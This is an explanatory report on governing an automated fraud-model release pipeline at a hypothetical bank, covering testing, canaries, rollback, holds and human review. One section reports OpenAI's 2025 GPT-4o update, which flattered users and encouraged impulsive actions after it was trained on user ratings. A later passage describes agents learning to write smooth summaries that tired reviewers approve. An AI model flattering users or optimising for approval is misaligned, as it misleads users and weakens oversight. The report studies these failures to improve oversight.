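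The study is a single-author preprint. It counts ties as failures, so many of these updates would have done little harm. Even so, the bank shouldn't assume its 1.2% is right if its pipeline uses the same payments to pick the best of several candidates and to judge the winner. In a harsher simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly too poor to release. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by 100, so that each candidate was tested at the 0.05% level, reduced this to 3.0%.

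Reusing test data over time has the same effect, especially when people choose new changes based on earlier results. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a model that was already ideal and tested them all on the same 100 cases. After each approval, the developer pushed further in the same direction. With an ordinary test at the 10% level, the developer got at least one inferior model approved 75% of the time. By the end, the test indicated that the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

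The most reliable remedy is fresh data. The bank gets some every night, but if it tests on the last month of labelled payments, about 29 of the 30 days were also in the previous night's test. If a candidate passes because of a quirk in those payments, later candidates may pass for the same reason for weeks. The bank could keep a separate sample of payments that the nightly test never uses, and compare the live models with the original versions on it every quarter. If the models have improved on the nightly test but not on this sample, passing the nightly test is no longer good evidence that a new model is better.

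When fresh data are scarce, the bank can limit how often it uses a test set and how much anyone learns from it. Feng and colleagues let developers see only whether a change passed. Even then, 15 tests can produce so many sequences of results that a simple correction has to allow for 32,767 possible models. In another simulation, a procedure using that correction approved an average of only two of 15 updates. When the developer also described the planned updates in advance, the procedure could use the similarity between the planned and actual models, and it approved an average of 5.5.

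A pipeline with a fixed recipe has an advantage here over an engineer who reacts to each result. But the engineers who maintain the recipe also read the results, and they need details to repair a faulty candidate. The bank could give them full scores from a development set but only a pass or fail from the promotion test. The independent experts would see everything.

### Comparing models on live traffic

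Some faults appear only with real customers, so a canary release is a second test. Jönsson and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for each stage of a release in advance but treating them as provisional, because evidence from actual use matters most. Arnold and colleagues suggest training a second program on the labelled test set to estimate the model's accuracy on unlabelled traffic. They also recommend giving each transaction an identifier that links the model's output to the business result. If a customer of the bank later complained about a payment, the identifier would show which version had scored it.

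A canary often has too little data to show whether two models differ. Suppose the live model would block 100 of 100,000 payments and the candidate would block 110. If the two models handle different customers, a gap of ten could easily be due to chance (z = 0.7). The comparison is more precise if both models score the same payments and the pipeline uses only one of the answers. For example, if both models block the same 90 payments, the candidate alone blocks 20 and the live model alone blocks 10, then z is 10 / √30, or 1.8.

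Balachandran's method is based on disagreements between models. If two models disagree on only 0.1% of cases, their accuracy can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. In his experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. When labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample of all cases.

The bank would struggle to copy this method because it fails if the choice of which cases to label depends on their outcomes, and the bank mostly hears about fraud from customers who complain. Blocked payments may also have no label, so some of the evidence is missing for payments on which the models disagree. The bank could fill some of the gap by phoning a random sample of the affected customers to ask whether they made the payment.

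Checking the results repeatedly as data come in also raises the chance of a false positive. An ordinary two-sided test with a 5% error rate gives a false positive about 19% of the time if it is checked at ten evenly spaced points. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes newer tests whose error rates hold no matter how often anyone checks. They treat the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the claim being tested. The game is fair if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

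These guarantees also rest on assumptions that real data can violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that one family of detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecast data, at every threshold tried. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data next to any guarantee. The bank can easily get this number by running a canary in which the "candidate" is a copy of the live model, since every alarm is then false.

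### Signs that a test has stopped working

A pass rate near 100% is the easiest sign to see. Under the bank's assumptions, at most 81% of candidates should pass. If 99% do, either the candidates have improved or the test can't distinguish good candidates from bad ones. *Through the looking glass*, a paper on drug trials, explains why the second possibility is easy to miss. A trial designed to show that a new drug is better will probably fail if it can't detect differences, but a non-inferiority trial may succeed for that reason. European regulators suggest including a placebo group where possible, since a sound trial should show that the placebo is worse.

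The bank can do the same by submitting models it has deliberately spoiled, for example by training them on payments with an empty currency field. If the test rejects 59 of them in a row, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such models would pass. This is little evidence about other kinds of fault, so the bank should copy the faults from its past incidents. It should also check how often candidates disagree with the live model. In Balachandran's experiments, harmless retraining typically changed at most about 0.3% of predictions. If the bank's candidates differ that little, a high pass rate may not mean the test is too lenient.

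Exceptions, which promote a model without a test, are harder to see because they don't appear in the pass rate. If 20% of candidates are worse than the current model, 100 exceptions lead to about 20 bad promotions, the same number as 1,600 promotions that passed the test. The pipeline owner should count exceptions every month, record who asked for each one, and treat a rising count as a reason to repair the test or stop the promotions.

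The last sign is a threshold that someone edits shortly before a release. There may be a good reason, such as a change in how the bank labels fraud, but a person who already knows the candidate's score can always find a threshold it passes. Sunaryono recorded a digital fingerprint of each analysis plan before running the analysis, so that readers could detect later changes. He kept these records himself, so readers have to trust his timestamps. The bank can ask the independent experts to hold the fingerprint of the current thresholds, and apply a new threshold only to candidates trained after the experts approve it.

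## Rolling back, pausing and switching off

About 146 bad candidates pass the promotion test each year under the bank's illustrative figures. The bank needs a plan for when one of them, or a fault elsewhere, makes a live model worse. It can retrain the model, alert a person and wait, restore an earlier version, or stop. The right choice depends on the cause, which the bank often doesn't know at first.

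| Response | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Fraud rings have changed their methods, and enough recent payments have labels. | The data feed is broken, so the new model learns the fault. |
| Alert a person and wait | The evidence is unclear, and the live model still works tolerably well. | Losses are growing faster than the person can respond. |
| Restore an earlier version | The trouble began with a new version. | The earlier version no longer fits current fraud or the systems around it. |
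| Stop | No version is safe, or nobody knows the cause. | Nothing adequate takes the model's place. |

If the bank pauses the pipeline, the current models stay in service and nothing replaces them. If it switches a model off, it has to decide on payments another way, such as by fixed rules, with staff checking the large ones.

Switching a model off can cost less than leaving a faulty one running. Suppose a model stops 1,600 frauds a month, worth $300 each on average (illustrative, like all the bank's figures in this section). Without it, the bank loses at most about $670 more an hour, compared with the $2,000 an hour that a model refusing honest customers costs. The advantage shrinks over time because fraudsters will notice that the model is off.

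### How one set of rules chooses a response

The Retrain-Alert-Rollback rules of Sadeghian and colleagues select among the first three responses. They don't include switching a model off, so a bank that adopted them would have to add that option.

The pipeline retrains only if a detector has flagged drift, enough cases have labels, and the live model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points (the default threshold). The labels must cover 70% of a training window that spans 2,700 cases and starts where the detector estimates the drift began, so the new model learns only from cases from that point on.

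The loss of accuracy is hard to measure because a detector takes time to detect drift, so the cases just before its alarm may already be affected. The rules therefore skip the 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift and measure the earlier accuracy on the 1,000 cases before those. Skipping cases reduced the error in this measurement from 8.1 points to 0.3 in a test with a sudden change, but raised it from 0.4 points to 3.7 in a test with a gradual change because it excluded good evidence.

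The pipeline alerts a person when it can't retrain after a drift alarm, and also when accuracy or the data look somewhat unusual but the detector has flagged nothing. If the missing labels arrive while the drift flag is still active and the other conditions hold, the pipeline retrains without waiting for a response to its alert. The bank's engineer on duty would need to know that ignoring an alert can lead to a new model.

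A retrained model then goes through the canary. It handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels, and then all cases until another 600 have labels. The pipeline rolls back for any of three reasons:

- Poor performance: the new model's accuracy is more than three points below the old model's.
- Corrupted data: a feature's average or spread is more than three standard deviations from normal, too many values are missing, or a feature is stuck at one value. Several checks in a row must find a problem.
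- Failure to beat a trivial baseline: the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. This catches a useless candidate that looks good only because the live model has become useless too.

While labels are missing, the pipeline can also abort the canary if the new model gives every case the same answer, the old model's answers still vary, and the two disagree often. Disagreement alone isn't a good reason to roll back, because if the right answers have reversed, a good new model will disagree with an outdated one almost every time.

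A candidate that survives all this must still pass the promotion rule, z = (n01 − n10) / √(n01 + n10) ≥ 1, where n01 counts the cases that only the new model got right and n10 those that only the old model got right. Here are three possible results from the 600 labelled cases at the end of the canary:

| Only the new model right (n01) | Only the old model right (n10) | Difference in accuracy | z | Result |
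|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | +1.7 points | 1.4 | Promote the new model |
| 24 | 20 | +0.7 points | 0.6 | Keep the old model, with no hold |
| 20 | 44 | −4.0 points | −3.0 | Roll back and start a hold |

In the middle row, the candidate has caused no problems, but there isn't enough evidence in its favor to justify a change, so the pipeline discards it and carries on.

All this takes a long time when labels are late. The pipeline waits for labels once before it retrains and again in each of the two canary stages, so a bank whose labels take three weeks would need at least nine weeks to respond to one change. If fraud rings changed their methods every two months, the bank would never catch up. Sadeghian and colleagues predicted this problem, and their results are consistent with it. The rules beat a policy of retraining at every drift alarm on two of the three data streams where changes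 were far enough apart. They lost on three of the four streams where changes came too quickly and roughly tied on the other. The sample is small, and one of the two wins became a loss when the researchers used a different kind of model.

### Why a hold should depend on the cause

Without a hold, a pipeline that has just rolled back could retrain on the same bad data and repeat the failure. But during a long hold it can't respond to real drift. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore use a strict hold after corrupted data and a softer one after a bad candidate.

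The strict hold lasts up to 5,000 cases and ends early only when 200 cases in a row look clean. The soft hold lasts 1,500 cases but can end early if a minimum time has passed, enough cases have labels, the data are clean, and accuracy has dropped by three times the amount that normally justifies retraining. The higher accuracy threshold stops the pipeline from immediately repeating the retraining that just failed.

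The researchers compared this design with a single hold of 5,000 cases. In the planned test, neither version was in a hold when the real drift arrived, so the test couldn't show whether the design helped. They then built a new data stream to make drift arrive during a hold. The single hold blocked retraining when the drift arrived in all 30 runs, whereas the strict hold had ended 146 cases before the drift. Overall accuracy was 67.0% with the two types of hold and 62.5% with the single one. According to the paper, both versions would have been in a hold if the drift had arrived 200 cases earlier. So the design can help, but the test didn't measure how often it would.

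The strict hold ends after 5,000 cases even if the data are still corrupt, a weakness that matters for a bank. If the data check misses the corruption, a rollback looks like the result of a bad candidate and starts the soft hold instead.

### Results on 13 data streams

Sadeghian and colleagues compared their rules with six other policies:

- never retraining
- retraining on a schedule
- retraining at every drift alarm
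- sending alerts but never retraining
- retraining at every alarm, with a canary
- retraining at an alarm only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

The rules did not perform best overall. When the scoring penalized a retrain as much as one wrong prediction, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm scored best or tied for best on every stream.

The rules did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, they beat never retraining, scheduled retraining and retraining at every alarm, but only when the cost of one retrain equaled that of 41 to 1,013, 146 to 1,706, 162 to 1,984, and 237 to 961 wrong predictions, respectively. Retraining more often worked better below each range, and never retraining worked better above it. If a wrong decision costs a bank $2 and a retrain costs $50, the ratio is 25, which is below all four ranges. The four streams are also not fully independent,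 because they come from two original datasets, on electricity prices and forest cover. Three of them contain artificial drift.

The rules did less well against the policy that weighed benefit against cost. That policy beat them on 10 of the 13 streams when a retrain was counted as equal to ten wrong predictions or fewer. When a retrain was counted as equal to 1,000, the rules did better on five streams and worse on seven.

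When each retrain was counted as one wrong prediction, the rules scored better on 11 of the 13 streams without the canary, and so without rollback. This seems to be mainly because the canary rejected many candidates that would have helped. On the forest data, the pipeline without a canary retrained 99 times, compared with about 61 times with one, and made roughly 14,000 more correct predictions out of 581,000.

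The test of corrupted data is the most discouraging for a bank. The researchers made one kind of corruption obvious and designed another to slip past the data check by changing the units in part of the data and deleting some values. At the bank, for example, a few merchants might start sending amounts in cents instead of dollars. The check caught 99.9% of the obviously corrupted cases but only 0.5% of the subtly corrupted ones. The canary was supposed to catch the rest, and it did trigger rollbacks. Even so, the rules scored about 26,000 correct predictions lower than retraining at every alarm, or 5% of all cases. This was partly because the rules trained their models on fewer labelled cases than the other policies did.

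The rules avoided some unnecessary retraining. On the five streams with artificial drift, they retrained before the drift began only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained at every alarm. On most of those streams, though, this came with a lower overall score.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A score that counts every mistake equally is a poor way to judge a fraud model, because fraud is rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model blocks four of them along with six honest payments. It makes seven mistakes, counting the fraud it missed, while a rule that never blocks anything makes only five. The trivial-baseline check would therefore roll back a model that stops 80% of fraud.

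The answer changes if the bank adds up what the mistakes cost. If a missed fraud costs $300 and refusing an honest payment costs $20, the model's mistakes cost $420 and the rule's cost $1,500. Sadeghian and colleagues' software allows unequal costs, but their experiments didn't use them, and they warn that doing so might change the rankings.

The researchers also recorded the largest drop in accuracy, measured over 500 cases at a time, to look for sudden failures that an average hides. Adding a canary to the policy of retraining at every alarm made this drop smaller on only six of the 13 streams. So the experiments don't show that canaries reliably prevent sudden failures, at least as measured by accuracy. They also don't show that canaries would be unreliable for a bank, because the same two-point drop could mean forty stranded customers or forty payments that someone checks and releases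 a minute later.

Averages can also hide harm to a particular group. Sadeghian and colleagues suggest adding conditions for subgroups. They also warn that an automatic rollback in credit, healthcare or fraud can silently bring back known faults that retraining was meant to fix. The bank should therefore store a note of known faults with every old version, and show it to the engineer whenever a rollback restores that version.

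### How a reversal made Knight Capital's losses worse

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release on 1 August 2012. During the failure, its staff made things worse by removing the new software from some of their servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account. Machine learning was not involved, but a pipeline could make the same mistake.

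The software was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The function used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the function, for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

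1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
2. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
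3. After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders that the exchanges had already filled.
4. While the router was still trading, staff tried to find the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers as well.

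In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on market access.

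The old code had been harmless on those seven servers in July. By 1 August, the flag in the incoming orders meant something else, so the earlier version was no longer safe. The staged release had not exposed the problem, because orders using the flag only began on the day of the failure. The bank would have the same problem if it restored a model trained on amounts in dollars after the feed had switched to cents.

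Stopping the router would have been safer than rolling it back. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Senior staff could see a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display account limits or stop orders, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

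### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Knight's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but in April 2025 OpenAI took days to recognise a problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the usual measures looked good. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts, and the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company decided to release the update.

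Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their results with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems.

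Employees who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to the new version. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results. In its post, OpenAI writes "we decided to launch the model" because of positive signals from users, and calls this the wrong decision. It doesn't name the person or team that made it.

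The A/B test had a weakness that the bank should look for in its own tests. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used such ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model trained to get good ratings will probably do well on a test that measures them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two posts, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second post adds that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

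The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The service had 500 million weekly users, and the rollback couldn't undo the advice the model had already given.

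The bank could benefit from a quick change like the one made to the instructions. While waiting for a rollback, an engineer might raise the score above which a model blocks payments, so that it refuses fewer honest customers. Changes to that score normally need approval, so the bank should approve one emergency value for each model in advance.

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

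- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a launch even if the evidence is only a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the deployment process.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

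The first promise matters most because it changes what happens when testers' impressions conflict with measurements. Someone still has to decide how strong an impression must be to count. The company made these commitments in the week after the failure, and neither post contains evidence that they worked.

### Keeping an earlier version ready

A company can't restore a model version that it didn't keep. Sadeghian and colleagues advise organisations without a system for storing model versions to build one before they automate anything else. The bank needs to keep more than last night's model. If a fault takes three weeks to show up in the labels, the pipeline may have replaced the model 21 times by then, and all of those versions may share the fault. Keeping 60 nights of all 40 models means storing 2,400 versions.

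The bank should mark two earlier versions of each model to roll back to. The previous night's version is the best choice when a new candidate fails immediately. For slower faults, the bank needs the newest version whose payments have nearly all been labelled, because it is the only one of the two with a record of working. It will be at least several weeks old and will miss some recent kinds of fraud.

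A rollback has to restore the model file along with everything it depends on, including its list of features, its blocking score and the table that sets which payments it handles. The bank may also have to roll back other models with it. For example, if the bank restores an old merchant model that rates petrol stations as too safe, models that have since adapted to more accurate ratings would let more fraud through at petrol stations.

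Qin and colleagues include this kind of problem in their checks on new robot skills. Before activating a new version, their system tests whether rollback, fallback and safe stopping would still work. It also runs the new version in the background, which in their simulation revealed 40% of the faults that isolated tests had missed. The bank can do the same with its old versions. Every night, it can run both marked versions of each model on recent payments and check that:

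- each feature exists, with the units and format the model expects
- the share of payments the model would block is plausible
- the other models and the marketing team's systems can read its scores
- no known fault makes it unsuitable

If a version fails, the pipeline should stop treating it as a safe choice and alert someone to repair or replace it. If Knight had similarly checked its old router code against the new orders, it might have found that the code was no longer safe.

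These checks don't show how long a rollback takes or whether the staff know how to do one, so the bank should also rehearse. Once a week, at a quiet hour, the engineer on duty could restore an earlier version of one model for a small share of payments, time it, and then return to the live version. After 59 successes in a row, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar rollbacks would fail. That would take more than a year of weekly rehearsals, but real rollbacks would count too.

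Rehearsals carry their own risk. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem and not asking what else might send faulty orders. The bank's rehearsal should therefore end with a second check that the live versions, data and settings are all back in place.

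### Stopping and restarting the pipeline

Any engineer on duty should be able to pause the whole pipeline without asking permission. On an ordinary night, about 32 of the bank's 40 candidates are at least as good as the models they would replace, and delaying each one costs $500. A needless one-night pause therefore costs about $16,000. A fault in all 40 models, at $2,000 an hour each, would cost that much in 12 minutes. The bank should tell its engineers that it expects some false alarms and won't blame anyone for them, because an engineer who has to justify every pause will hesitate.

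A pause should block new candidates and changes to settings, but leave monitoring and automatic rollback running, since a bad model may already be live. The pipeline should try only one automatic rollback for each fault. If the figures don't recover, the bank has probably misunderstood the cause, and another rollback might make things worse, as one did at Knight.

The engineer also needs a written rule for switching a model off. For example, if a model is blocking more than three times its usual share of payments and a rollback hasn't corrected this within 15 minutes, she switches the model off and fixed rules take over. She doesn't have to understand the cause first. The rule should allow for days such as the start of the holiday sales, when unusual figures may be normal.

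Restarting can wait, so it should be harder than stopping. The bank could use three kinds of hold:

| Hold | What starts it | What it blocks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a bad candidate | The pipeline rolls back a model that performed poorly. | Retraining and promotion of that model | Three nights with normal figures. Two people can agree to end it sooner if the restored model is failing badly. |
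| After corrupted data | The pipeline finds a fault in a data feed or rolls back because of one. | Retraining and promotion of every model that uses the feed | The feed has been clean for two nights, and the feed's owner and a second person have confirmed the repair. It never ends on a timer. |
| After a manual stop | An engineer pauses the pipeline or switches a model off. | Everything she has stopped | A second person who didn't order the stop agrees to restart. |

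The second person is there because an engineer who has worked on a problem all night wants it to be over and may accept the first explanation that fits. A simple test is to run the faulty candidate or the corrupted data through the pipeline's checks again. If it still passes, the bank hasn't fixed the problem, even if the figures have returned to normal.

It may be impossible to find a second person at three in the morning. Waiting for one while the pipeline is paused usually costs the $16,000 a night, which the bank can afford for a night or two. Switching off a model costs more, up to $16,000 a day for each one, so the bank should have a second person on call for that case. When the two people agree to restart, they should begin with one model that handles few payments and that no other model depends on, and watch it for a night before they release the rest.

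## Choosing the people who oversee the pipeline

The bank's rules for rollbacks and holds rely on an engineer on duty, a second person, a pipeline owner and a group of independent experts. None of them could do the whole job alone, because the engineer who can stop a model in seconds may know little about fraud, and the expert who could explain the fault is probably not on duty. The table compares seven candidates for overseer at the hypothetical bank. The figures are again illustrative.

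| Candidate | What they know | What they can do | What may bias them | Decisions that suit them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How one model works and what data it needs | Change the model's code and training settings | Credit for releasing new models | Proposing a new type of model, explaining a faulty one |
| Pipeline owner | The rules and their results across all 40 models | Propose rules and assign staff | A wish to show that the pipeline works | Choosing error rates, margins and limits |
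| On-call engineer | What the systems are doing right now | Pause the pipeline, roll back, switch a model off | Fear of causing an outage | Emergency stops |
| Independent risk reviewer | Testing methods and past failures | Approve or reject rules | Delay costs the reviewer nothing | Approving the pre-approved range and new types of model |
| Change committee | What other teams plan to change | Delay or refuse a release | Each member can leave the reading to the others | Coordinating changes that affect several teams |
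| Senior executive | The bank's total losses and its appetite for risk | Provide money and staff, or close a service | Revenue targets, and bad news that arrives late | Setting the total loss the bank will accept |
| Outside auditor | The records, and how other firms work | Report to the board or a regulator | The bank pays the fee | Checking each year that people followed the rules |

The model developer knows the most about any one model and also gains the most from its release. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this kind of problem a role conflict. Their example is a manager who must watch a hiring system for unfairness and also invite only the best applicants to interview. These duties conflict if correcting an unfair result means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. The bank can still use the developer's knowledge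 by asking for a written explanation of each new type of model and letting somebody else decide.

Independent reviewers, by contrast, tend to err toward caution. SR 26-2's "effective challenge" requires them to have expertise and standing, but they lose nothing when a good model waits another week. The bank should therefore show them the cost of rejecting sound candidates, which is $500 a night for each one, alongside the cost of approving harmful ones.

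### Approving every release

The most common answer is to have a person or committee approve every release. Software teams have done this for decades, so there is some evidence about the results.

DORA, a research programme that now belongs to Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people for *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). It grouped teams by how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how fast they recover from a failure, and what share of their changes fail. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations had a clear approval process that people could get through promptly were 1.8 times more likely to be in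 the top group.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against review boards than it seems, because two of DORA's four performance measures are about speed. The low performers released software between once a month and once every six months. A board that meets every fortnight slows releases by design, so part of the association follows from how DORA defines performance. The result on failures matters more for oversight, but it is only an absence of evidence.

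Failed releases may also lead to heavier approval rather than result from it, since DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after releases have gone wrong. A survey at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. DORA also recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, mostly among people who already knew its favoured methods. Its warning that heavier approval "will make things worse" is stronger than this evidence allows. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a consultancy's account of its own survey, similarly reports no correlation between sending every change to a board and fewer failures, but a strong one between effective change management and better availability.

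Records of real changes avoid some of these problems. For *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The firms' change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Of the firms' nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

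Firms send their riskiest changes to the boards, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the boards did harm. A 90% approval rate doesn't prove that they were careless either, because if 3.8% of major changes fail, even a board with perfect foresight would approve about 96%. The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The FCA suggests that many boards act more like flight control than a check on quality. It also found, in agreement with DORA's survey, that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, although those firms may differ in other ways.

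DORA's current advice, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change while automated tests check for faults. This still prevents any one person from controlling a change from start to finish, a safeguard many regulators require. At the bank, peer review suits changes to the pipeline's own code and to the promotion test. It works less well for a nightly candidate, because only the model's weights are new and a colleague has nothing to read except test results. DORA would keep the change board for coordinating teams, improving the process and settling trade-offs between speed and risk. The bank's board could, for example, ask the marketing team whether it still uses the fraud scores before anyone changes their scale.

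### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Lawmakers often treat human review as a safeguard without examining how well people review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

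Green argues that all three fail. An agency can escape the first kind of rule by adding a person who clicks "approve". Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule an algorithm, and most studies find that they judge this badly. Police in London, for example, believed a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake by often overriding an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. None of the policies gives a standard for recognising "meaningful" input.

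Most of this evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory prediction tasks, so it doesn't measure how well a bank employee would judge a fraud model. But it does mean that anyone relying on human oversight should have to show that it works. Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which agencies must justify in writing both the algorithm and the proposed oversight, with evidence that the oversight works, and win public approval before they use either. A bank doesn't need a public vote on its fraud models, but its independent experts could refuse to count human approval as a safeguard until someone has measured how many bad candidate models the reviewers catch.

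One well-studied reason people miss mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and check less for oneself. Skitka and colleagues (1999), whose experiment Green draws on, distinguish two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't raise an alarm, and errors of commission when they follow the system's advice despite contradictory evidence. A reviewer at the bank would make an error of omission by not opening a chart because no check had flagged it, and an error of commission by approving a candidate model that passed its test even though the chart showed blocked payments doubling.

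Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to other work when a system is nearly always right, so inattention isn't simply laziness. On the bank's figures, a reviewer would see about 80 sound candidates for each harmful one.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people also get worse at oversight the longer they do it. AI agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, which the paper calls approval fatigue. People who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill they need to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. At the bank, a reviewer who hasn't built a fraud model in three years may no longer notice that a test result is too good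 to be true.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the system learns to produce smooth summaries. The bank would create the same loop if it rewarded a learned promotion policy for each candidate model that a reviewer approved.

The evidence for automation bias is much stronger than the evidence that AI agents cause lasting loss of skill. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' accounts of their own experience and on an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine only returns results, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder,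 but it isn't evidence that people won't adapt.

### Measuring and improving review

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are checking carefully. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Users could be approving out of fatigue, or the agent could mostly be asking to do sensible things. At the bank, a perfect reviewer would approve 98.8% of the candidates that pass the promotion test, only 1.2 percentage points less than a reviewer who approved everything without looking.

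To tell them apart, the bank can plant candidates with known faults among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, and suggest a break, a change of duties or retraining for a reviewer who misses too many. The tests would also give the bank an estimate of *d*, the share of harmful candidates a reviewer catches, which it needs for its cost test. Measuring *d* takes many planted candidates. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If the reviewer catches 30 of 100, the range is still 21% to 40%, which is too wide to show whether *d* exceeds the 35% at which approving nightly candidates becomes worthwhile. Planted faults may also keep reviewers more alert than usual, so the tests could overstate *d*.

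Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. Here is how the bank might use each:

- **Strategic friction:** The reviewer sees a candidate's results and writes down a verdict before learning whether the pipeline would promote it.
- **Decision design:** The pipeline presents a night's candidates as one batch, with the combined change in blocked payments at the top, and leaves routine checks to software.
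- **Behavioural monitoring:** The bank checks whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- **Training and exercises:** Every few months, reviewers build and test a small fraud model without help from the pipeline.
- **Workload and scheduling:** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Role design:** Nobody who benefits from a release reviews it, and nobody has a target for the number of approvals.

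The paper takes a position and reviews earlier research, but it doesn't test these remedies together, and some are new proposals. It acknowledges that behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that staff may game any measure the employer watches. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the review window open while doing something else. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder. For nightly promotions, decision design probably helps most, because it removes most of the reviews and leaves time to do the others properly.

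### The on-call engineer at 3 a.m.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- **Causal power:** The person can change what the system does, or at least its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** The person can decide on an action and carry it out.
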